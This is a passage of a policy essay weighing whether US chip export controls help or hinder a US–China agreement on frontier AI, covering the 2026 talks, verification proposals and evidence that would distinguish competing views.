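Smuggled chips are faster than most Chinese ones, so their share of computing power would be higher, but they do not cancel out the effect of the controls. The argument from algorithms is also open to doubt. Developers with more compute can run more experiments, so Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect those with less to find better algorithms. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The point about adoption matters for economic competition, but much less for an agreement on the largest and most dangerous models.

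Chatham House recommends that the United States and its partners combine several layers of control. They could set compute thresholds, restrict what queries users can run on a model and at what scale, and verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it harder to get around all three than any one. The November rule adds something like the cloud layer. Since the adversary would agree to none of these controls, they amount to broader denial and would last only as long as Washington maintained them.

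If improving algorithms make chip controls obsolete, they should make treaty thresholds, such as a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, obsolete just as fast.

### Where the talks stand

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced talks on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. Senators' views did not follow party lines, according to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*. Republican James Lankford supported the talks, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal feared they would lead to intellectual property theft.

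In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The White House said that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue restrains development or includes verification. War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to one another, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop supplying information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

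Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be new, though a government can share its test methods without showing anyone a model or a data centre. The leaders endorsed closer communication at Shenzhen, but what the incident channel would cover and how it would work remained unclear. The obstacles are also bureaucratic. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI, and American evaluations are voluntary and incomplete, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and does not expect it to produce a single arms control treaty.

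Trump has rejected calls for constraints on AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which puts him closest to those who would rely on an American lead. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

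### What negotiators told Gladstone AI

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. They have since interviewed leading arms control negotiators, and report that these negotiators do not expect a US–China AI treaty under present conditions. Jeremie Harris gave two reasons of his own, telling the podcast host Liron Shapira that the Senate would have to ratify a treaty and that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped.

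The Senate is an obstacle, but presidents have found ways around it. Nixon submitted the 1972 Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution, and Obama treated the 2015 Iran deal as a political commitment. The lack of technology is a more serious obstacle, and chip controls can't supply that technology. The Harrises expect a deal to follow a disaster, perhaps an AI system cutting off power to millions of people, after which Trump would negotiate directly with Xi. They want the United States to have enforcement tools ready before then.

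Chip supply could help enforce an AI agreement. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also bound. She proposes agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in chip use, that would oblige developers to slow or pause specified work. Because perfect verification is impossible, she writes, the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalties severe enough, that complying makes sense. Cutting off chips could be part of the penalty. But it would punish only the side that buys them, so China would presumably want a comparable penalty, most obviously withholding its rare earths.

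### Evidence that would separate the views

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A lead can replace an agreement | American developers slow down and Chinese models stay as far behind | Chinese models catch up within months |
| Controls give leverage | Beijing accepts a check on its AI work in return for chips or memory | Beijing refuses such a trade while still short of chips |
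| Controls obstruct an agreement | Beijing accepts checks only after Washington lifts the controls, or accepts jointly built monitors but not American ones | Beijing's position stays the same whatever happens to the controls |
| Chips are a weak card | Chinese models catch up while the gap in computing power stays wide | The gap between models follows the gap in computing power |

The Hindustan Times column cites a Reuters report that tighter chip and distillation controls were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. Training a large model takes months, so an effect that fast would more likely come from the limits on distillation than from the chip rule. Researchers would need to compare models trained before and after the rule, and separate the two causes, before attributing the slowdown to either.

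The leverage and obstruction explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that China will respond when the United States relaxes its controls. If the controls give leverage, China should make concessions while they are in force to get them lifted, but if they obstruct an agreement, it should concede nothing until they are gone. The relaxation of December 2025 could have tested this, but the United States asked for revenue and not for any limit on AI.

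A small trade would be a better test. The United States could offer licences for a fixed quantity of high-bandwidth memory in return for a list of China's largest AI data centres, and supply a matching list of its own. Satellites can already find many of these sites, so neither side would reveal much. If China refused, fear of exposure would be an unlikely reason, and the refusal would suggest that Beijing distrusts the negotiations or no longer needs the memory.
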